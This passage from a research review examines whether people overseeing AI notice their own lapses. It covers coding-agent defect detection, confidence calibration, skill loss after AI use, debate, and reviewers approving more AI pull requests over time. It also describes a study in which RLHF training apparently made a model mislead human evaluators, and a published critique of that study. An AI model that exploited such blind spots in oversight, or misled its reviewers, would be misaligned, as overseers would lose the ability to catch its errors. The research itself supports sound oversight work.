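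This experiment had no group without AI, so it can't establish that AI caused the overestimation. The researchers had also picked questions that the AI got wrong unusually often, so participants who expected its usual accuracy would overestimate their scores for that reason alone.

Earlier research examined the opposite problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied 249 people and, according to Koch, found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

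This is consistent with the newer results, because people can be overconfident about different things. Someone who overrates their own reasoning will reject good advice, and someone who overrates the AI will accept bad advice. Asking "How confident are you in this answer?" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of overconfidence. An employer would learn more by asking overseers how many errors they think the AI makes and, separately, what share of those errors they think they catch.

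### Do people mistake the AI's work for their own ability?

Koch combines these and other findings into an account called metacognitive decoupling. In this account, AI improves what people produce much more than their understanding. People then judge their own ability by what they produced, so their opinion of it rises while their understanding stays much the same. Koch contrasts this with the common idea that AI simply strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect.

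Part of this account fits the second law-school study, in which people with AI scored 3.6 questions higher and rated themselves 3.5 questions higher. However, Koch's chart of the account shows the gap between actual and self-assessed performance widening with AI. Koch labels the chart's values as illustrative, and the results from the study's group without AI do not support them.

The law-school studies also offer some evidence on whether people confuse the AI's ability with their own. Participants in the first study estimated how many of the 20 questions they could solve without AI, averaging 11.64 before the study and 11.61 after it. Solving 20 problems with ChatGPT did not, on average, make them think they had become better at logic. Their estimates were also lower than the 13.62 that people in the second study estimated after working without AI.

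This is weak evidence against Koch's account, since people may have repeated their first answer and one session is short. But it shows why the wording of a self-assessment matters. The press release's phrase "our cognitive performance" could mean a person's own ability or their results with a tool, and the estimate that was nearly four questions too high was of results with a tool.

### When confidence follows accuracy

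None of these experiments followed a person whose judgment was getting worse. But they include several comparisons in which people's accuracy differed for a known reason, and these show how much their confidence changed with it. The last column of this table divides the change in confidence by the change in accuracy, as in the measure of tracking, so 1 means that confidence changed by as much as accuracy did.

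| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Change in self-estimate or confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with AI instead of without (second law-school study) | +3.60 of 20 questions | +3.51 questions | 0.98 |
| Reading the AI's full reasoning instead of only its answers (*Explaining Too Much?*) | −0.72 of 10 questions | −0.01 questions | 0.01 |
| One more wrong chatbot answer among seven questions (Shaw and Nave, first experiment) | −5.6 points | −1.1 points | 0.2 |
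| A wrong chatbot answer instead of a right one (Shaw and Nave, third experiment) | −37 points | No significant change | About 0 |

The third row needs some explanation. People's accuracy on a question was 39.5 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Over seven questions, each additional wrong answer from the chatbot therefore lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, but it lowered overall confidence by only 1.1 points. Even at the far end of the margin of error, confidence fell by 2.9 points, about half the fall in accuracy.

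The fourth row covers the same people, who rated their confidence after every question. Their confidence was about as high when the chatbot had misled them as when it had helped, despite the large difference between good and bad advice. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right.

People adjusted their self-estimates almost perfectly when they could see the reason for the change, which was whether they had ChatGPT, but barely adjusted when the reason was hidden. The tired participants who lowered their ratings may have done so because they knew how long they had been awake. An overseer's gradual loss of skill or care would usually be hidden, so the last three rows are probably the better guide to how well overseers would notice it.

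That is an inference, though, because none of these experiments observed a person's judgment declining. The first three rows compare different people, and in the last two, the AI's answers got worse while the person stayed the same. Someone whose own checking is declining might notice changes that these participants couldn't, such as skipping steps they used to take or struggling with a problem they once found easy.

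Repeated use could also change the result in either direction. Shaw and Nave note that their participants had only one set of encounters with the chatbot, and ask whether trust would grow or shrink with experience. Their feedback experiment suggests that people become more selective about when to follow the AI if they learn of every error. Overseers learn of only some errors, and if the AI is good, they may work for weeks without discovering one.

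## Experiments on whether reviewers notice that they have missed an AI agent's errors

Someone who oversees an AI agent has to decide how to check its finished work and when to stop checking. They can approve faulty work, and they can also wrongly believe that they checked it well enough. Dissanayake and colleagues studied both mistakes, first in interviews with 12 regular AI users and then in an experiment with programmers.

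The interviewees who lowered their scrutiny on purpose did so because they were in a hurry, the task mattered little or the AI had been doing well. Those who realised only afterwards that their scrutiny had dropped often noticed because something had visibly gone wrong. The interviewee whose AI cited a nonexistent article said that the discovery "snapped me out of it". Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. Staying in conversation with the agent did not ensure close scrutiny, as one interviewee described long exchanges that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had just failed.

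If people rely on visible failures to alert them to their lapses, they should stay unaware of lapses that cause no visible failure. The experiment tested this prediction by giving the same people some defects that caused visible failures and some that didn't.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in, and they were told in the instructions that this check covered only basic functionality.

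Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect that passed the check in another, and failed the check in another, where a comment exposed the problem. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the second round. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

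Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They readily dealt with the visible failures, but this barely tested their judgment because they couldn't hand in the work until it passed the check.

Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The researchers report these figures only for tasks with silent defects, so they can't be compared with confidence in correct code.

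Confidence also varied little between tasks of very different difficulty:

| What the code was for | Silent defect | Fixed by | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Listing who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Showing the status of equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
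| Ordering a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Adding up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People were most confident on the task they did best, so their ratings gave some information about their accuracy. But only one of them got the class times right, and they were about as confident in those times as in the work as a whole.

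More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, unlike the weak performers in the visual puzzle study by McIntosh and colleagues. One possible reason is that a beginner with a coding agent gets working code anyway and so never feels stuck. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they ran the test cases and accepted it.

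### How people missed the defects

Almost everyone did some checking. The researchers used the logs, people's messages to the agent and, where these were unclear, video from the participants' glasses to trace how far each attempt got. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
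| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but ignored them. A generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code, might not expose this error. A more thoughtful participant might reasonably test a cancelled charge, but the code handles those correctly. Entering an approved charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should then be zero. The participant would still have to notice that the displayed total is wrong.

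In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence of the defect, so they had seen nothing that should have lowered their confidence. To doubt the result, they needed to think of something they hadn't tested. That takes much the same knowledge as finding the defect, which is what the dual-burden account of the Dunning-Kruger effect would predict. One participant did this on the tag task by noticing that the supplied example didn't mix upper and lower case and then testing that requirement.

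Only five failures came from people misunderstanding evidence they already had, so asking reviewers to think harder about what they have seen would address a small part of the problem. It seems more promising to ask them what their checks could not have revealed, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Feeling thorough and being thorough

In this experiment, perceived oversight (the two self-ratings), behavioural oversight (visible checking) and effective oversight (resolving the defect) often did not match. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts but resolved only 28 defects, so a manager who saw that a reviewer had run extra tests would learn little about whether the tests were any good. Typing and cursor activity were also poor indicators of success. When people resolved a defect, they spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, compared with 43%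 when they did not), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor a smartwatch's heart and breathing measures reliably distinguished successful attempts from failures.

Thoroughness ratings distinguished caught defects from missed ones better than confidence ratings did. They averaged 4.14 when people caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves high did not spend longer or run more tests than people who generally rated themselves low. Sleep researchers similarly found that self-ratings reflected changes within a person better than differences between people.

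This result warrants caution because people who find a defect know that they have found one, and may have inferred from this that they had been thorough. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, and some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

A better reason to prefer the thoroughness question is that it is about the checking, while the confidence question is about the finished code. Someone who trusts the agent can be confident in code they barely looked at. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program with AI, even respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in themselves than to the checks they reported.

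### When performance changed during the session

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They went beyond the required check about as often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but recognised the defect more often in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

The flat average in confidence doesn't prove that anyone was unaware of their own improvement. Participants had just seen their first-round results, and many had learned that work they were confident about was wrong. One participant thought they had done well on all three tasks, found out that they had failed one, and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Such a person had good reason to become less confident in general but more confident in their new way of checking, and the two changes could cancel out.

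An earlier experiment avoids this complication because it gave no feedback. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people judged whether product reviews were real or AI-written. Over the course of the experiment, they became faster and slightly more accurate, but their confidence steadily fell, so confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Their judgment improved rather than declined, and recognising AI-written text is a different task from finding errors in an agent's work. But this is one of the few cases in which researchers observed both accuracy and confidence changing in the same people.

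The programming experiment may also show reviewers' judgment declining very quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to restore their trust, which would be a rapid form of habituation.

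The result is fragile, since the 11 attempts came from only six people. It also doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, in which the extra care merely wore off. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects when these came before the visible failure in a round, so the detection rate should have returned to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Either the correct task made people less careful than they were at the start, or much of the difference is due to chance. The researchers don't compare confidence between the two orders, so their data can't show whether people sensed that they had relaxed.

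### Other experiments with reviewers

The gap between confidence and detection also appears outside these six tasks. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly.

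Participants in Kaufman and Murali's study took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. As in the coding-agent experiment, time was a better clue than confidence to whether someone had missed an error. Programming experience made no detectable difference, unlike in that experiment. Kaufman and Murali had the larger sample, but their task was narrower, and someone with years of experience building software may seldom have written assertions.

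The way an AI system presents its work can change confidence without changing accuracy. When a comment beside an assertion left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than when they saw no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99), but they were no more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. People who read an AI-written explanation worked faster than those who read the full article and remained highly confident, but they caught fewer of the errors. People who instead saw the article's three most relevant passages were also fast, and were about as accurate as those who had the full article.

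Warnings about uncertainty don't reliably help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing an AI system's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

The clearest example is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 12 employees of a technology company reviewed the results of web tasks carried out by an agent running GPT-5, and half of the results were wrong. Each person reviewed four results with a standard interface, which listed the agent's steps, and four with a new one, which also listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent rated as met.

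Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. What changed was their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the standard interface, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a correct one. An employer could have used that difference to choose which approvals to recheck. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. The sample is tiny, and the margin of error on the rise from 3.64 to 4.82 barely excludes zero. Still, the result suggests that reviewers' awareness of their own mistakes can change with the interface, because the same people had some sense of their mistakes with the standard interface and none with the new one.

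*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using AI to understand code increased people's measured mental load, although the work felt easier. If reviewers take that ease as a sign that they are doing well, it will mislead them.

### When confidence does mean something

Some evidence from AI debates, however, suggests that people can partly tell when their judgments are less reliable. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about scientific and technological developments that few of the judges would have known about. After reading a debate, judges were right 61% of the time. In the 28% of judgments where their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, which implies about 56% in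 the rest.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 judges. Changing how one side argued shifted verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, even though the evidence stayed the same.

Hearing AI systems debate seems to help people judge claims better than hearing from one AI system alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two using the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who says "50%" every time scores 0.25. Debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, the score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so people would have done better to say "50%" every time. An overseer who reads an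 agent's account of its own work is closer to the single-adviser situation, since nobody is arguing that the work is wrong.

Feedback can also make people's confidence a better guide to whether they are right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people saw pairs of texts and had to say which one a human had written. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and at that level of certainty they did worse than chance. Those who got feedback were right far more often at the same level. The two groups' average confidence did not differ significantly, so feedback seems to have taught people when to be confident instead of making them more cautious overall. The coding-agent experiment gave participants results for only three tasks before the second round, which did not significantly improve the match between their confidence and their success.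 Three results may be too few to learn from, especially when each task has a different kind of defect.

### A hard task or a worse reviewer?

These experiments mostly tested people at one level of ability on a difficult task. A reviewer who used to catch every error and one who had never been any better would produce the same result, so missing an error while confident does not by itself show that a reviewer has failed to notice a decline.

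Task difficulty also explains much of why confidence failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, though not why it was so high. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. In the standard model behind d′, someone at this level who had no bias for or against flagging, and whose confidence perfectly reflected the evidence behind each answer, would still have an AUC of only about 0.6, barely above chance.

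A reviewer's error rate can also rise without their judgment declining, since the AI's output may have become more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an example involving RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. After one version of this training, human evaluators' error rate rose from 43% to 58% on questions about a story and from 31% to 46% on programming problems, although their ability hadn't changed. They often accepted wrong answers with high confidence.

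Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind that experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the story, so it could reward only persuasive arguments. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model in one of the settings, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. This casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but people in the original experiment still confidently accepted wrong answers. Nobody has repeated the human part of the study with the corrected training.

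The experiments suggest that a decline would be hard to detect from confidence ratings. In the coding-agent experiment, people were only about 0.2 points more confident on a five-point scale when they had fixed a silent defect than when they hadn't. If that relationship held for a reviewer whose detection rate fell from 50% to 30%, their average confidence would drop by about 0.04 points, which neither they nor their employer would notice. The difference in thoroughness ratings was about three times as large, so the same decline would lower those by 0.13 points, which is still small. A reviewer might notice a decline in some other way, such as by remembering that they used to test the edge cases.

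The rarer defects are, the more often a reviewer's confident approval is right, even if the reviewer misses just as large a share of them. The researchers planted silent defects in a third of the coding tasks, and half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong, but current agents do much better than that on some kinds of work. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that agents' versions of standard Linux utilities failed less often than the human-written originals.

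Participants may have brought this confidence from their ordinary work, where it was reasonable. Several said that the tasks felt low-stakes or that they would check more carefully if the result mattered, so real reviewers may try harder. But real reviewers also encounter errors much less often, and the errors in a strong agent's work are probably subtler than an ignored refund. It is unclear which of these differences matters more, and a one-session experiment can't show how a reviewer's care changes after fifty results without an error.

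## Experiments on whether people notice lasting changes after using AI

Researchers test whether using AI changes people by taking it away and measuring what those people can do, or what they think, without it. A few researchers have also asked participants whether they noticed a change. Most of these tests took place within minutes of removing the AI, so they show that an effect continues after the AI's help ends, but not that it lasts for weeks.

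The experiments on skill compare people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, so they mostly measure missed learning rather than lost ability. An experienced overseer who loses skill at least has better past performance to compare themselves with, but someone who learned less than they otherwise would have does not.

### Students with a chatbot tutor

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey. According to Koch, 994 students took part. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on their own and took a closed-book exam whose problems closely matched the practice ones.

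The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others had either a plain chat window running GPT-4 or a version that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. The scores below are out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| | Books and notes | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
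| Exam score without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| How students thought the exam went, compared with the books group | – | No worse | Significantly better |

Students who had practised with plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had used books, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students who had received hints from the AI scored about the same as the books group but thought they had done better. Both groups of AI users therefore overestimated their results, even though they answered the survey just after taking the exam without help.

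Students may have judged their exam performance partly by how practice had gone. The hint group did far better in practice than any other group and was also the group that thought it had gained. Bastani and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The plain chatbot's effect was also too small for any one student to detect. It lowered scores by 5.4 points, while scores in the books group had a standard deviation of about 28. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the books group would outscore a random student from the plain GPT-4 group only about 55% of the time. The researchers needed dozens of classes to find the difference, so it isn't surprising that students missed it. The hint group believed in a gain that didn't exist, which is better evidence that practising with AI can mislead people about what they have learned.

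When the researchers sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors of logic on a practice problem did not reliably lower students' scores on the matching exam problem. The researchers concluded that the main harm came from students using the chatbot as a crutch. One of them, Alp Sungu, said that students tend to use such tools "as an answer machine" (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Checking the chatbot's answers can reveal its mistakes, but it won't show students the practice they missed by not solving the problems themselves.

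### Programmers learning a new library

In contrast, programmers in a smaller experiment seem to have partly noticed that they had learned less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, with or without an AI assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI on reading Trio code, finding bugs in it and explaining its main ideas.

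Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. This gap is much larger than the one in the Turkish experiment, though both are often summarised as a 17% loss. The programmers' gap was 17 percentage points, while the students' was about five points, which is 17% of a low average. By the same bell-curve calculation, a random programmer who had worked without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time.

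The gap was widest on debugging questions, which is discouraging for oversight because an overseer's job is to find faults. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned debugging by running into errors and fixing them. The typical participant without AI encountered three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user.

After the quiz, participants rated how much they had learned on a seven-point scale, and the AI group gave lower ratings. Nine people in that group left comments, and five of them regretted how little they had taken in. One felt they had become lazy and had read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have. Another thought they had a good overview but still had "a lot of gaps". There was no similar regret in the four comments from the other group.

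However, the AI users found the quiz about as difficult as the other group did, although they scored much lower. If they had fully realised how much less they knew, they should have found it harder. The quiz itself may also have shown them the gaps in their knowledge. Shen and Tamkin didn't ask people before the quiz how much they thought they had learned, so the experiment can't show whether the AI users would have noticed those gaps without it.

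Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the AI. Seven participants who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the lower scores may partly reflect weaker programmers. But if how people use the AI does affect learning, they have some evidence about their own learning without taking a test, because they can remember whether they worked something out or pasted it in.

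### Giving up sooner

Some of the loss after AI use comes from people giving up, which they almost certainly notice as they do it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered reading questions in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and in the fraction experiments the researchers told them that their pay didn't depend on their answers.

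The table shows the results for the final three problems, which everyone attempted without AI. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Second fractions experiment | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
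| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading experiment | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions therefore removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

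In all three experiments, extra skips account for about half of the drop in problems solved. People know when they have skipped a problem, although they may not know that they would have kept going if they had never used the AI. They are less likely to know when they have answered wrongly. Similarly, an overseer might skip tracing a difficult function, or trace it and misunderstand it. Asking overseers what they skipped could therefore reveal part of a decline, but not the misunderstandings they failed to notice.

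The second experiment also comes close to measuring a decline within the same people. Among participants who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, the share of problems solved fell by 11 percentage points from the initial test to the final problems. It rose by one point among people without AI and by five among those who had used it for hints. Since people chose how to use the AI, those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, although their initial scores were similar.

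Liu and colleagues report no measure of how participants rated their own ability, so their results show a change but not whether participants noticed it. They suggest that people learn what they are capable of by working without help, and that AI use may therefore damage self-knowledge as well as skill, but their experiments didn't test this.

### Believing one has found a strategy

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied both skill and belief in one experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*. The 132 participants solved puzzles by working out the order of six objects from clues. They worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, and then alone again. The AI was always right, and it revealed the position of one object per puzzle to some participants and of three to others.

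Most people got better at the puzzles, so the experiment measured how much AI help affected their improvement. On average, the people whose AI revealed three positions did about as well afterwards as those who had no AI. But the average concealed a difference between people who had started out weaker and stronger:

| | Correct placements per minute at the end, no AI | Same, after AI that revealed three positions | Agreement with having "found a strategy", no AI | Same, after AI that revealed three positions |
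|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half at the start | 3.36 | 2.63 | 4.13 | 4.37 |
| Stronger half at the start | 4.82 | 5.19 | 4.06 | 4.04 |

Weaker participants who had used this AI did worse than weaker participants who hadn't, but believed more strongly that they had found a strategy. If these were the same people before and after, their confidence would have risen as their performance fell. Stronger participants did somewhat better after using the AI, and their belief barely changed.

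The evidence for this mismatch is weak, because each of the four groups had only about 20 people and Wu and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in belief. The survey item is also ambiguous. Someone whose strategy was to ask the AI early and work out the rest from its answer might truthfully say they had found a strategy. That would have worked well in the middle of the experiment but been useless at the end.

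### Shifts in confidence and opinion

AI can also change people's judgments without changing their skill. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 while seeing an AI's predictions and confidence, and another 40 alone, and stated their confidence in each prediction. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%.

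Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's when they worked with it and remained closer afterwards, while their accuracy stayed at around 64%. Only participants who never learned whether their predictions were right showed a clear lasting shift. Among those who got immediate feedback, the final gap between their confidence and the AI's did not differ significantly from the gap at the start.

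Koch describes the result as people's confidence staying elevated, but Li and colleagues measured how far it was from the AI's confidence in either direction. Moving toward the AI's confidence can make a person's calibration better or worse, depending on where they start. Suppose two people are both right 64% of the time, but one starts out 70% confident and the other 95%. If each moves five points toward the AI's confidence of 80%, the first becomes more overconfident and the second less so.

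Overseers are at risk if their confidence comes to depend on the AI's confidence instead of their own performance. A reviewer whose confidence settles near 80% because the AI's does may stay that confident when their accuracy falls. Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish this, since nobody's accuracy fell. It also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so practice with the task might explain some of the shift in confidence. The main results don't show whether people noticed the shift.

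Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people about AI's influence on them in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). In one experiment, people worked with an accurate AI system, a biased one and an erratic one to estimate how many of the dots on a screen were moving in a particular direction. The biased system increased the bias in people's own estimates about as much as the accurate system increased their accuracy. Yet people thought the accurate system had influenced them more.

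This is the most direct evidence that people can underestimate how much an AI has distorted their judgment. Participants recognised the influence more readily when it came from a system worth following, but an overseer most needs to notice the influence of a bad system. However, judging dots differs greatly from judging code or legal reasoning, where people can explain their standards and compare them with other people's.

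Writing assistants can similarly shift opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and their answers in a later survey moved toward that side. Most of those who used it described its suggestions as balanced and reasonable. The shift doesn't necessarily reflect worse judgment, since some of the suggestions may have been good arguments. But someone who thinks an assistant is balanced has little reason to check whether it has shifted their views. Participants wrote only one post, so the experiment can't show whether months of work with an AI would shift an overseer's standards.

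### Is this harder to notice than tiredness?

Overseers may find it harder to notice lost skill or shifted standards than tiredness, though none of these experiments compared the two. A fading skill, unlike tiredness, causes no bodily sensation, and work done with AI can still look good after the person's own ability has declined.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) develop the second reason in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a theoretical article with no new data. Someone who stops doing a job altogether knows that they are out of practice. A surgeon who operates with an AI assistant keeps doing the job well, so they may believe that their skills are as sharp as ever, even though they have stopped practising some of the thinking, such as choosing a technique or identifying landmarks in the body.

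Macnamara and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using automation. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was and recognising failed instruments. An overseer's work is closer to this kind of monitoring than to handling the controls. If overseers decline in the same way, they may lose the skills they would need to notice that something is wrong.

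The Turkish students' beliefs and the dot experiment support the hypothesis, and the logic puzzles support it more weakly. In each case, people's performance or judgment got worse and at least some of them did not notice. By comparison, people kept awake for 60 hours rated themselves as doing worse when they were, and even exaggerated their decline in arithmetic.

The programmers' experience counts against it. They had no bodily signal and their finished code worked, but they still reported learning less. Their comments suggest they judged this by remembering how they had worked, such as skimming the documentation or not stopping to understand an explanation. This fits the coding-agent experiment, in which people's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence in the result. Overseers could also judge by how they worked, at least while they still remember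 how they used to work.

People also don't always mistake the AI's work for their own ability. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, solving 20 logic questions with ChatGPT barely changed people's estimates of how well they could do unaided. But if an overseer's unaided ability had fallen, an unchanged estimate would be too high.

Overseers may get a sign of their own decline when they work without AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to an AI finishing tasks in seconds, doing the same work themselves feels like more effort. An overseer who notices this might conclude that they are out of practice. They might just as easily conclude that the task is tedious and hand it back to the AI, in which case they would lose both the practice and the chance to notice the extra effort.

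The experiments probably make noticing a lasting change look easier than it is for overseers. The students and programmers answered the survey just after taking a test without AI, and overseers seldom take such a test. They were also judging a single session, while an overseer's skill might fade over months. But experienced overseers have an advantage, because they can remember what they used to be able to do. Experienced people can still lose skill. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a study in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28% to 22% after a period of AI-assisted colonoscopies.

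In a direct test, experienced reviewers would predict how many planted errors they would catch without AI, and researchers would then count how many they caught. The researchers would repeat both steps after the reviewers had worked with AI for several months, and also after a few short nights. If the number of errors caught fell by a similar amount in both cases, but the reviewers lowered their predictions only when they were short of sleep, the result would support the hypothesis.

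## Workplace evidence: activity records and self-reports

Workplace evidence can cover much longer periods than most experiments with AI, but it usually lacks either a measure of people's work or their own assessment of it. Activity records can show that people's behaviour changed but not whether they knew it, and surveys record how people feel without testing how well they work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that collected both kinds of information from the same people, but about their speed rather than their judgment.

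### Reviewers who approved more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest set of records, which comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The records are reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. The study covers pull requests that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted during seven months of 2025. It follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

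They then sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience of AI agents' requests the reviewer had at the time:

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

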